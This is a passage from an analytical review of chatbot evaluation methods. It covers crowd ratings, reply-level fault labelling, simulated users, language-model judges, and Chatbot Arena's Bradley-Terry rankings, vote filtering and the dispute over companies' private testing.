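The researchers estimated that about 40 conversations per pair were enough. They took random subsets of the 45 and looked for the smallest number that gave the same ranking at least 95% of the time. In the persona group, 25 were enough when they left out either Lost in Conversation or the baseline, which were nearly tied.

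Forty conversations are probably too few for a new study. Any two sets of 40 drawn from the same 45 conversations share at least 35, so their rankings will usually match. Two sets of 40 new conversations would differ more.

### Why the baseline beat Hugging Face

The baseline beat Hugging Face in 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. Deriu and colleagues note that this contradicts ConvAI2, where Hugging Face scored 0.24 points higher. That lead was too small to show which was better, but the 77% win rate suggests a large difference in the baseline's favor.

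The lack of a human partner probably explains much of this. The baseline also won 74% of the self-chat comparisons, and a chatbot that breaks down when talking to itself may also break down with other chatbots. A person can keep the conversation going by answering a strange question sensibly or moving on.

Raters also answered different questions, about enjoyment in ConvAI2 and about who is human in Spot The Bot. The baseline picks existing lines instead of composing its own, and such lines may sound human even in a dull conversation. But BERT-Rank also picks existing lines and came fifth.

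Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing readers ConvAI2's original conversations and asking which chatbot sounds more human. If the baseline won, the choice of question would explain the reversal. If Hugging Face won, the lack of a human partner would be the more likely cause.

### Is passing as human the right goal?

Deriu and colleagues argue that chatbots learn from conversations between people, so it is fair to test how well they imitate people. They claim only that failing the test is a useful way to tell chatbots apart, not that a chatbot that passes understands the conversation. This is reasonable for the chatbots they tested, many of which could be recognized by their nonsensical replies. People also tend to enjoy talking to people, and ConvAI2's workers rated human partners above every chatbot.

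A chatbot can be good without passing as human. Alexa Prize customers knew they were talking to a machine, and some of them valued the information it gave. Answering a hard question instantly and in detail may make a chatbot more useful, but also easier to identify as a machine. A chatbot that claims to have a job and two children may pass more easily, but many users would prefer that it not lie. Sounding human also doesn't make a conversation interesting, since many conversations between people are boring.

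Spot The Bot also works only if readers can recognise the chatbots as bots. Deriu and colleagues assume that every chatbot will eventually fail to pass as human, and their survival analysis measures how long that takes. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, readers judged a language model with refined instructions to be human as often as they did real people. If several chatbots pass that easily, the test can't show which is best.

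### Labelling faults reply by reply

ABC-Eval still uses conversations between people and chatbots, but someone other than the participant judges them. Finch and colleagues had readers answer yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply in conversations between students and four chatbots, such as whether the reply contradicted something the chatbot wrote earlier, ignored the user or got a fact wrong. Each question corresponded to one of 16 labels, including a few for good behaviour such as showing empathy.

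Readers worked on a few related labels at a time. They first labelled three practice conversations and received an automatic explanation of their mistakes after each one. Only those who made few mistakes on the third could continue.

The detailed labels that Finch and colleagues finally recommend took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, more than five times as long as rating the conversation as a whole. At $20 an hour, labeling costs about $5 per conversation, on top of the cost of collecting it.

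In return, developers learn what to fix, which an average score of 3.2 out of 5 would not show them. About 15% to 20% of replies violated common sense, or two or three in a typical conversation with 15 chatbot replies. About 10% ignored what the user had just written, and fewer than 1% were hard to understand.

The labels also distinguished the chatbots better than overall ratings did. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the label for wrong facts showed a significant difference in all six pairs of chatbots, and the label for self-contradictions in five. Readers' overall ratings from 1 to 5 showed a significant difference in only one pair, and so did their overall choices between two conversations.

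Part of this advantage may be statistical. Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 chatbot replies, and the test for the labels appears to treat each reply as independent evidence. Faults often cluster, for example when one misunderstanding spoils the next three replies, so the replies provide less evidence than 480 independent ones would.

A label can also distinguish between chatbots without showing which one people prefer. The label for wrong facts distinguished every pair of chatbots, but it poorly predicted the students' own ratings of their conversations. The label for violations of common sense predicted those ratings much better, yet distinguished only two pairs. Finch and colleagues therefore suggest using the labels alongside an overall rating, which they think may be the most cost-effective measure of general quality.

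### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues applied five evaluation methods to the same chatbots and concluded that no method is best overall. In three of the methods, crowd workers judged a conversation while having it or immediately afterwards. In the other two, workers compared finished conversations, as in ACUTE-Eval.

The researchers compared the large version of BlenderBot with three alternatives. One was the same program without a minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. Another was about 30 times smaller, and the third was trained on Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogue. The table shows how often workers chose the large version when asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation.

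| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller version | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies while chatting | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply while chatting | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score the conversation at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Choosing between replies worked best in the comparison with the chatbot that had no dialogue training, probably because someone in the middle of a chat notices an ill-fitting reply more easily than someone skimming the text later.

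The 93% also depends on how the researchers counted. Workers preferred the large version's reply 80% of the time, but the figure rose to 93% when the researchers ignored the first reply and counted each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more of the remaining replies.

Choosing between replies changes the conversation too. After each choice, the chat continues from the reply the worker preferred, so a chatbot's worst replies are left out of the conversation. With this method, workers might not have noticed that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions, because they could have chosen the other chatbot's reply whenever the questions became tiresome.

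The results for reply length are the most troubling. Workers who saw both chatbots side by side strongly preferred longer replies, but workers who talked to one chatbot and then scored it showed only a slight preference. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing both makes the difference in length more obvious. They count this in favour of comparison, because they expected the large version to be better and took a higher win rate as a sign of a better method. But ordinary users talk to one chatbot at a time, and if they barely notice the difference, a method that produces an 82% preference may exaggerate how much it matters to them.

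The methods also took different amounts of work. Choosing between replies took an average of 5.7 hours per pair of chatbots for one question, and comparing finished conversations took 6.0. Judging chatbots one at a time took 4.4 hours per chatbot for all three of the study's questions and both kinds of score. At those rates, judging four chatbots one at a time would take about 18 hours, while choosing between replies for all six pairs would take about 34 hours for a single question.

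Single scores were less precise, however. Smith and colleagues divided each method's data into 45-minute blocks of work and checked how much the win rate varied between blocks. When comparing the large and small versions, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points with self-chats and 15 with scores at the end. Reaching the same precision with scores would take nearly three times as many hours. But the scores also showed a bigger difference between the two chatbots, so neither method was clearly more efficient in this case.

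### Language models as users

Self-chat and Spot The Bot use the chatbots under test as conversation partners. Researchers now often instruct a separate language model to play the user instead. This simulated user can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but it doesn't get bored as real users do, and an evaluation should partly measure that boredom.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made the largest comparison here of simulated and real people. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, always with the same customer-service program. For each habit, such as being polite, they measured how close a model's rate M was to the human rate H:

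similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, a similarity of 48 out of 100. For short messages, the rates were 1.0% and 29.0%, a similarity of 7.

Zhou and colleagues combined such figures with measures of task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

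The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give all the necessary details at once, and when something went wrong they politely tried another approach, whereas a real person might complain. The customer-service program completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. More capable language models didn't reliably make more realistic customers. Four models trained to imitate users or characters didn't solve the problem either, and the researchers think they had trouble following the instructions.

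The choice of simulated user can affect results as much as a real difference between chatbots. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the customer-service program the same and changed only the language model playing the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. An error that affects every chatbot equally wouldn't change a ranking, but if two teams test their programs with different simulated customers, a gap of that size between their results may have nothing to do with the programs.

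Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the tasks where the program had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On those where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with 39.0%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and 30.8% on the first set of tasks, although a program that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth attempt.

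The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The program also succeeded less often with these speakers (39.4% compared with 50.6%). A developer who tested only with simulated customers could miss these differences.

Zhou and colleagues studied customer-service tasks and warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation. Someone chatting about pets, for example, has no order number to reveal too early. But a partner that is always polite could be an even bigger problem in small talk, where a chatbot's main risk is that the user loses interest.

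*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes a test closer to ordinary chat, based on real conversations between people and AI assistants. A detector trained on these conversations gave the refined simulated users an average human-likeness score of 0.990, compared with 0.989 for real people, but the researchers had again used the detector's scores to refine the simulated users. On separate measures of how users share information and ask for clarification, the refined version was slightly less realistic than the standard one. So a simulated user can pass the test its developers chose and still behave unlike a person in other ways.

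Better simulation may still help developers. The same researchers trained one customer-service program with the refined simulated customers and another with standard ones, then had real people use both. The first had a success rate of 36.4%, and the second 29.5%. With 239 chats split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 percentage points, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

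### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a conversation and score it. This is much cheaper than paying people to do it, and the model can apply the same instructions to every conversation. The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), one of a series of research competitions, tested such judges.

In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), students talked to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for about 15 turns and then filled in a survey. Competing teams built programs to predict their answers about ten qualities, including empathy, relevance and overall quality. The test set had 120 conversations with six chatbots.

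No team beat the organisers' example, a small Llama model with simple instructions. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for overall quality but averaged only 0.17 across the ten qualities. Even that average overstates the model's performance, because the organisers ignored minus signs. For trust, skill and proactivity, the model tended to give higher scores to conversations that people had rated lower. Counting those results as negative reduces the average to 0.12.

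All the judges also overrated Mistral relative to the other chatbots, which would have changed the ranking because people placed it much lower. Averaging more conversations wouldn't correct this shared bias. However, if the test set was split equally among the six chatbots, each had only about 20 conversations, so the human ranking was uncertain too.

Mendonça and colleagues allowed only language models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the strongest models, which are far larger, would judge conversations. Zhou and colleagues tested a much more capable model, GPT-5.1, on their customer-service conversations. Its ratings of how human the program seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale, and its ratings of overall quality were higher by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

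The human ratings in DSTC12 also had problems. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), whose team entered DSTC12, point out in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Conversations* that only one person rated each conversation. The scales also differed between the training and test data. Relevance was rated from 0 to 100 in the training data, although most scores were between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test data. One of the team's programs predicted relevance with a correlation of 0.79 on conversations set aside from the training data, but −0.10 on the test data.

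It isn't clear who gave the ratings. Elizabeth and colleagues say the organisers told them that the raters were Mechanical Turk workers or laboratory members, but the organisers' report describes students rating their own conversations.

With ratings this unreliable, a low correlation can make a good judge look bad. If a share ρ of the variation in single ratings reflects real differences between conversations, then even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only

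maximum correlation = √ρ

For single ratings of satisfaction, Müller and colleagues estimated that share at 0.30. If it were the same in DSTC12, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.55 with the human ratings, and a second person rating the same conversations would reach only 0.30. The Llama model's 0.38 for overall quality would then be slightly better than the second person's result. This is only an illustration, because Müller and colleagues studied outside readers of conversations about films. But it shows why a judge's correlation means little unless researchers also report how well people agree with each other.

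### The circularity of checking against human ratings

Researchers look for substitutes for live human ratings because those ratings are noisy and may be biased, but they usually check the substitutes against the same ratings. *ACUTE-EVAL* compared its rankings with earlier participants' scores, and Deriu and colleagues compared theirs with ConvAI2's. Finch and colleagues chose their labels partly by how well the labels predicted the students' ratings.

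This makes it hard to interpret agreement or disagreement between a substitute and human ratings. They may agree because both are right, or because both score long replies too highly. When they disagree, as Spot The Bot and ConvAI2 did about Hugging Face, either the substitute or the human ratings may be wrong.

Some checks of an evaluation method don't depend on human ratings being right. *ACUTE-EVAL* had workers compare a chatbot with itself, and their choices split close to 50–50, as they should. Researchers can also deliberately damage a chatbot, as Ji and colleagues did to screen their workers, and see whether the method ranks it lower. These tests can expose a method that finds differences where there are none or misses obvious ones, but they can't show which of two good chatbots people would enjoy more.

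For that question, people still have to talk to some of the chatbots. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare programs broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. A team choosing between chatbots could use a substitute to narrow the field, then spend its budget for live conversations on the chatbots whose scores are close. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Hugging Face and the baseline, the team would need about 220 usable conversations with each, if the true gap is 0.24 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9.

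## Volunteer conversations at larger scale: public voting sites

ConvAI2's organisers collected 1,209 conversations from unpaid volunteers and rejected all their ratings. Since April 2023, the website Chatbot Arena has ranked chatbots entirely on the opinions of unpaid visitors. By June 2026 they had cast over 82 million votes, according to Arena, the company that now runs the site.

Chatbot Arena began as a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It reported more than 5 million monthly users at that point, and the figure had doubled by June. Other sites have copied the idea for narrower purposes. *DSArena* (2026) introduces a site for data analysis and also describes Copilot Arena for programming and SciArena for scientific questions.

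Public voting sites evaluate chatbots live by pairwise comparison. A visitor types any message and sees replies from two unnamed chatbots side by side. The visitor can keep talking to both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. After the vote, the site reveals the chatbots' names.

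### From votes to a ranking

Counting each chatbot's wins would be unfair, because some chatbots face weaker opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each chatbot a score R, and the difference between two scores determines how often one should beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

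A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every chatbot's score would change nothing.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. A is then about 141 points above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes, even though no vote has compared them directly.

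Suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 55 of 100. No three scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit spaces the chatbots about 35 points apart, which implies that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. Results like these can occur when voters care about several qualities that a single score combines, for example if C is funnier than A but less accurate.

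The gaps at the top of the real ranking are small. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, the leader would beat the runner-up in 51% of votes and Kimi K3 in 56%.

Detecting such gaps takes many votes. If a chatbot has n votes against opponents of similar strength, the 95% margin of error on its score is at least about

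margin = 680 / √n

With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place in the ranking, the margin is about 22 points. In September 2026 IT之家 listed margins of ±5 points for a chatbot with 27,189 votes and ±4 for one with 72,099. These margins are slightly wider than the formula gives, partly because Arena gives more weight to pairs of chatbots that have been compared less often.

ConvAI2 might have managed with far fewer votes. If its volunteers had cast 1,209 votes on the six finalists, each chatbot would have been in about 400 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 34 points, which is small enough to detect a chatbot that wins 60% of the time. Changing the question may therefore have mattered as much as changing the scale.

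### Why careless votes do less harm

Arena's visitors have a better reason to take part than ConvAI2's volunteers did, because they can use leading chatbots for free and usually want an answer to a question of their own.

| | ConvAI2's volunteers | Arena's visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Main attraction | Curiosity about chatbots | Free use of leading chatbots |
| Subject | Getting to know an invented character | Anything |
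| Rating | A score from 1 to 5 | A choice between two chatbots |
| Length | 44% of conversations had more than three turns | 18% had more than one turn in mid-2025 |
| Ratings left out | All | About 10% as duplicates and under 4% for trying to identify a chatbot; other shares unpublished |

A careless Arena visitor also does less damage than ConvAI2's "Bye" volunteer, who raised one chatbot's average, because a visitor who clicks at random doesn't know which chatbot the vote will help. If 30% of votes were random, a chatbot that should win 60% of the time would still win 57%.

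This protection works only against random votes. It fails if people can recognise the chatbots or if most voters share a mistaken preference.

### What Arena filters out

The easiest way to cheat is to ask a chatbot its name and then vote for a favourite. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if visitors cast them while the chatbots are anonymous. Arena also uses a language model to find messages such as "What is your name?" and removes the conversations that contain them. These conversations accounted for under 4% of votes in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

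A second filter limits repetition. Arena counts how often each message appears and, for the most common 0.5%, keeps a limited number of conversations and discards the rest. This removed about 10% of votes. The filter does not depend on which chatbot won, but it may affect some subjects more than others. If greetings such as "hi" are among the most common messages, it removes small talk more often than programming questions.

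Since September 2025 Arena has also dropped votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, but it hasn't published how many. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's first paper, describes an early version of such a test. The test calculates how surprising each vote is, given how earlier visitors voted on the same pair. It then combines these results for each user and flags anyone whose votes are too surprising overall.

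Chiang and colleagues tried this on 25 normal users and 25 whose messages were repetitive or meaningless. They describe the stricter setting as having about 90% true positives, because 13 of the 14 users it flagged were abnormal, but it missed the other 12 abnormal users. The abnormal users were also easy to identify by reading their messages. A person who usually votes sensibly but favours one company's chatbot whenever they recognise its style would be much harder to catch.

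Even a few such votes could matter, since Huang and colleagues changed which model led an older Arena ranking by removing just two votes. Arena's current margins of four or five points are a good reason not to take first place too literally.

In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards, and didn't explain why in the changelog entry. It may have had a good technical reason for choosing that date, but readers can't judge whether the discarded votes differed from the rest.

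The total discard rate can't be worked out from the published vote counts either. In April 2026 the text ranking contained about 5.8 million votes on 339 chatbots, according to messengerbot.app's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). Most of the gap between that and the 82 million votes reported in June may come from separate rankings for images, video and code, and from votes on chatbots whose names the visitor knew. Arena reports over 700 million conversations, but many took place in a mode where visitors aren't asked to vote, so the number who declined to vote is unknown.

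### Do visitors choose the better answer?

The first paper covers about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user. To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same conversations. The students spent three to five minutes on each conversation and looked up facts. They agreed with the users in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, and with one another in 79.4% to 89.8%.

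These figures are less impressive than they look, because every pair in the sample set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker chatbot.

| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Wins according to visitors | Wins according to the two experts | Visitor–expert agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% | 72.8% and 77.8% | 75% and 73% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% | 73.8% and 83.1% | 67% and 71% |

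The last column shows how often two people would agree by chance, given how often each favoured GPT-4-Turbo and with ties ignored. In one of the four comparisons, actual agreement was slightly below that level. Single votes are therefore about as unreliable as the single ratings in other studies.

Visitors and experts still picked the same winner overall. But a win rate of 76% to 81% corresponds to a rating gap of 200 to 250 points, while the top 22 chatbots in November 2026 were within 39 points of each other, so this check provides no evidence that visitors can rank chatbots that close in quality. Chiang and colleagues also found that visitors sometimes overlooked factual errors, which may be harder to notice now that chatbots are much better.

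Visitors may also favor answers for their appearance. In 2024 the operators added "style control", which extends the Bradley-Terry model with terms for an answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold phrases. If longer answers tend to win whichever chatbot writes them, the model counts that advantage as an effect of length. LMSYS (2024) reported that, on difficult questions, this moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third. Arena still uses the method.

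The correction can be too strong. A long answer may win because it contains more useful information, and the model can't separate that effect from a preference for length.

### Short exchanges

Arena measures replies better than conversations, because most of its conversations have only one turn. In the first Arena paper, conversations averaged 1.3 turns. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that 17.76% of a set of 140,000 conversations from 2025 had more than one turn, counting only the first vote in each session.

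Some visitors stay much longer, and one session contained at least 118 votes. But after each vote the site brings in two new chatbots and gives them the previous winner's reply as context, so each later pair continues a conversation that other chatbots started.

When LMArena included later votes as well as first ones, all of Google's Gemini chatbots scored lower and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. The Gemini chatbots did better in later rounds if the previous winner was also a Gemini chatbot. Arena also began collecting votes by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and later found that chatbots did better in these votes when the earlier replies came from the same company's chatbots. It now corrects for this in those votes.

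Voters who leave after one reply can't notice faults that emerge over a longer conversation, such as the constant questions that hurt Hugging Face's chatbot in ConvAI2. Voters also don't have to decide whether to talk to the same chatbot another day.

The subjects also differ from small talk. About a quarter of the 2025 conversations involved programming, and LMArena classed over a third as hard. It may be harder to tell chatbots apart on easy subjects. In a small test in the first paper, which used another language model as judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 29 of 30 requests to program a game but on only 16 of 30 requests about films.

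Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents using signals from longer working sessions, such as how often users express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. This addresses the problem of length for tasks but not for conversation.

### Private tests and unequal access

Companies now value the ranking enough to build chatbots with it in mind. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes and concluded that a few large companies had an unfair advantage. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

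Singh and colleagues mainly object that companies could privately test unreleased versions under code names and publish only the best score. They found 27 such versions from Meta in the month or so before it released Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because one will score high by chance. With 1,000 votes each, the luckiest of 27 identical chatbots would score about 22 points too high on average. That is more than the 16 points that separated first place from fourth in November 2026.

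Arena replied that the effect is small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. The same rough calculation gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate is plausible. If the lucky version received 9,000 new votes, its 22-point bonus would fall to about 2 points. Arena also pointed out that a much larger figure, over 100 points, came from a simulation in which the critics chose the amount of variation themselves.

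Cohere had submitted identical chatbots that scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but this also supports its critics' case, because a company can exploit such chance differences by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores best.

A model that really has been adapted to voters' tastes keeps that advantage when new votes are collected. Arena says it is good to help companies find their best version, but this is true only if the version that wins votes is also better to use. The Llama 4 release showed the risk. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that the version that reached the top of the ranking wasn't the one Meta released.

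The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already allowed anonymous tests of unreleased chatbots. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every company could test several of them, so the earlier version evidently wasn't clear about this.

Access to data is a separate issue. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 chatbots with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Arena objected that open chatbots accounted for 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source chatbots separately, at 8.9%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%.

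Such data can help a company train its chatbot to do well on the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a chatbot's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this test used 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, although the questions came from Arena's visitors.

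Large companies received more data partly because their chatbots appeared more often. Arena says it shows the best chatbots more often so that visitors enjoy the site, and adjusts the scores to compensate. The critics want it to return to a method from the first paper, which picks the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. This would spread the data more fairly but make the ranking only slightly more precise, since in Chiang and colleagues' simulation, choosing pairs at random took only 5% more votes to estimate the scores equally well.

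Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 chatbots had effectively disappeared from the voting, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Voters never compare a retired chatbot with newer ones, so its score depends on old votes from a different group of voters and on the Bradley-Terry assumptions being right.

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. In its rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of retired chatbots and to mark scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It still lets companies test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. The critics' first demand was to publish every result, which would be the most effective way to prevent companies from showing only their luckiest score.

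Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million from that service. A co-founder said on the podcast Latent Space that companies can't pay to get on or off the public ranking. No evidence here contradicts him, but Arena's financial interest makes independent checks more important. Such sites are also difficult to run without enough paying customers. Yupp, a rival, attracted over 1.3 million users and closed in March 2026, as IT之家 reported.

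### Paying people to compare two chatbots

Researchers who can't attract millions of visitors can pay a few dozen people to compare chatbots. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained a language model to sound more human and recruited 69 people through Prolific to test it. Each participant made five comparisons. In each one, they played a doctor and exchanged at least two turns with each of two chatbots playing the same patient. They then rated which chatbot was more human-like on a five-point scale from "certainly A" to "certainly B".

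After removing corrupt data, Hasan and colleagues had 326 of the planned 345 comparisons, a loss of about 6%. They also automatically rejected unusually fast submissions.

| Chatbot | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B with the new training | 227 | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B without it | 207 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% |

Both versions of Qwen clearly beat GPT-4o-mini. Hasan and colleagues also call the 8-point improvement from their training clear, but its margin of error is roughly 9 points. The training probably helped, but a few hundred more comparisons would have made the case much stronger.

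They would also have been affordable. The median comparison took 3 minutes 24 seconds, which costs $0.85 at the study's rate of $15 an hour. A thousand comparisons would cost about $850. At the same rate, the 27,189 votes behind one leading chatbot's Arena score would cost about $23,000.

Paying people also lets researchers set the task and the minimum length, which Arena leaves to its visitors. A minimum of two turns is still very short, and the researchers could have required ten. They could also choose the question, which can change which habits win votes. When Hasan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, 22 of the 55 who answered mentioned brevity, whereas Arena tries to correct for a preference for long answers.
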